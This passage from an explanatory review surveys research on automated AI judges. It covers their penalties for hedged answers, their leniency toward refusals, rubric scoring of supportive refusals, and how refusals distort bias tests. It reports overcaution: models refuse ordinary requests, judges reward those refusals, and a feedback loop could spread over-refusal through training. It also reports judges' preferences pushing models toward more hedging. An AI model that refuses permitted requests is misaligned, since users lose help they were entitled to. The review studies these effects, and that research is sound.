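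*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) found a similar penalty when seven models graded answers to job-interview questions on a five-point scale. Hedged answers averaged 2.61, and confident answers with the same content averaged 3.28. The hedged average is 20% lower, although the abstract gives 25.6%. This is weaker evidence about scoring a chatbot, because no people graded the answers for comparison and an interviewer may have some reason to care how confident a candidate sounds.

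### Newer judges

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence of the opposite with three AI judges. They took 96 image descriptions, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The average score rose from 2.38 to 2.58 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2.19 to 2.35 with Claude Opus 5 and from 2.13 to 2.29 with GPT-5.5. All three increases were statistically significant.

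Liang and colleagues treat this as a bias because the claims about the image stayed the same. But the judges had flagged 56% to 64% of the original responses as containing something that wasn't in the image. A hedged false claim is less misleading than an unhedged one, and OpenAI's 2025 ranking also put it higher, so hedged responses may deserve slightly higher scores. The researchers added the hedges and the stock openings together, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which of the two the judges rewarded.

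Training on preference data from model judges can make a model hedge more. In a large set of preference pairs labelled by such judges, the winning responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the losing ones. After training on these pairs, a small image model produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The older datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied, by contrast, slightly favoured less hedging. Neither kind of data necessarily trains a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

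Newer judges have improved in other ways. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. They also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost far less to run. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the accuracy of a typical decision model from 99% to 42%. None of the tests involved hedges, and it remains unclear whether current judges still reject correct factual answers because of a hedge.

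### Lenient to refusals, harsh to hedges

The same model can grade policy refusals leniently and hedges harshly because the two require different judgments. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Pasch suggests that a model trained this way treats another model's refusal as good behaviour. A hedge doesn't signal good behaviour in this way, and a judge deciding whether an answer is right may take "I'm not sure" as evidence that it is wrong. Hedged answers were in fact correct less often in the quiz answers studied by Zhou and colleagues, so using hedging as a clue would be reasonable for a judge without an answer key, but a mistake for a judge with one. Trained reward models, which don't write out their verdicts, are also biased against hedges.

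The judges in the two findings were also compared with different people. Pasch's judges were more lenient than users who had just had their own requests refused, while Lee and colleagues' judges were harsher than graders who knew the answer and had no stake in the question. The closest thing to a hedge in the Arena data is a technical disclaimer, and the judges weren't consistently harsher on those than Arena's users were. A technical disclaimer lowered a response's chance of winning by 9 points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 12 with Llama.

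Non-answers tend to be short, so a grader's preference about length can also affect how it scores them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how much five judges favoured answers padded with filler, on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Whether a one-line "I don't know" beats a rambling guess may therefore depend on the judge.

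### Short refusals under a detailed rubric

An automated judge may score a refusal very differently from a person, even when it closely follows the same rubric. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed supportive refusals for dangerous requests about subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence. Graders using their rubric mark yes or no for whether a response refuses and whether it points to outside help. They also rate, from 1 to 5, its use of a recognisable psychological strategy and its fit to the user's situation. The overall score is the average of the four marks after each is converted to a range from 0 to 1.

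A bare "I can't help with that" scores 25 out of 100 under this rubric, while a short apology and a statement of inability earned full marks under OpenAI's rule for malware requests. The two standards cover different subjects, but they also reflect different ideas of what a refusal is for.

To choose an automated judge, the researchers had two people rate 50 responses. The selected judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, agreed well with both people on the yes-or-no criteria, with kappas from 0.65 to 1. On the other two criteria, its kappas were only 0.18 to 0.26, but the two people agreed with each other about as little (0.20 and 0.29). The low agreement therefore reflects the subjectivity of these criteria more than any difference between models and people.

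The judge and the annotators differed more clearly in how generously they scored. On psychological strategy, the judge scored responses 0.56 points higher than one annotator did and 0.94 points higher than the other. The second annotator gave the lowest or nearly the lowest mark to some short refusals that were mainly a safety statement and a list of resources, while the judge rated them highly. Raising the psychological strategy mark from 1 to 5 adds 25 points to a response's overall score. For comparison, the new system prompt raised the average overall score by about 20 points, from 71.9 to 92.0.

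Barmina and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the people scored the refusals against psychological theory while the judge scored them on what was reasonable given a one-line request. The paper is also inconsistent about which annotator was the psychology PhD student and which studied business informatics, so it isn't safe to attribute the low marks to expertise. The researchers use the judge only to compare versions of their model and advise caution about the judge's absolute scores for psychological strategy.

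### Refusals in tests for bias

A refusal may also count as a good response simply because it contains nothing objectionable. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about situations such as renting a room to someone, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. Only Llama 3.1 refused. In one set of prompts, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set, it refused 58 and 33, respectively.

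Tests for bias often discard refusals before scoring. The researchers put all 154 confirmed refusals back and ran seven instruments on them:

| Instrument | Refusals flagged as biased or offensive, first set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100% | 100% |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4.3B (model judge) | 85.7% | 69.2% |
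| Gemma 3 1B (model judge) | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (model judge) | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Mistral 7.2B (model judge) | 1.6% | 0% |

HurtLex flagged every refusal because its list of offensive words includes "can", which it found in "I can't". The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind. The other two judges treated nearly all refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the model look less biased against the people it refused more often.

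Counting refusals can hide a difference in how often a judge flags answers about two groups. Suppose a judge flags 40% of answers about North Koreans and 20% of answers about Americans, and never flags a refusal. If the model refuses half of the requests about North Koreans and none about Americans, counting the refusals lowers the first rate to 20%, the same as the rate for Americans. In the real data, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and including refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03.

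A better judge wouldn't solve this, because no single polite refusal shows that one group gets more of them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately. The study shows a limit of scoring responses one at a time. It doesn't show a gap between people and the best current judges, because the judges it used were small and nobody asked people to rate these refusals for bias.

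### Bias or a public-interest standard?

Pasch calls the judges' leniency toward policy refusals a "moderation bias" but doesn't claim that the users were right. If a judge is meant to predict what users want, these judges failed. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which models reward one another's refusals during training and evaluation while users grow more frustrated.

On the other hand, an automated judge didn't make the request and loses nothing when a model refuses it, so it may give some weight to people the user would ignore. On this view, the judges apply a public-interest standard, and their disagreement with users is not a mistake.

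A judge that scores responses on harm should favour refusals mainly when the request is dangerous, while one that favours refusals in general should also do so when someone asks for a rude joke. Pasch didn't break down the judges' verdicts by whether the request was dangerous, and the overall win rate is consistent with both explanations. In the earlier study, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that led to policy refusals. If GPT-4o had chosen the refusal for every flagged prompt and no others, refusals would have won 30% of the time, close to the 31% that Pasch found. But GPT-4o could also have reached 31% by choosing refusals equally often on harmful and harmless prompts.

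Both explanations are probably partly right, and an automated grader's scores deserve more trust when answering a request could hurt someone other than the user. But even if those scores account for the public interest, a developer trained the grader to do this, so its standard may just be that company's refusal policy.

The public-interest defence doesn't justify rejecting a correct answer because it expresses doubt. Doing so protects nobody, and if developers train models on such grades, users will get fewer warnings that an answer may be wrong.
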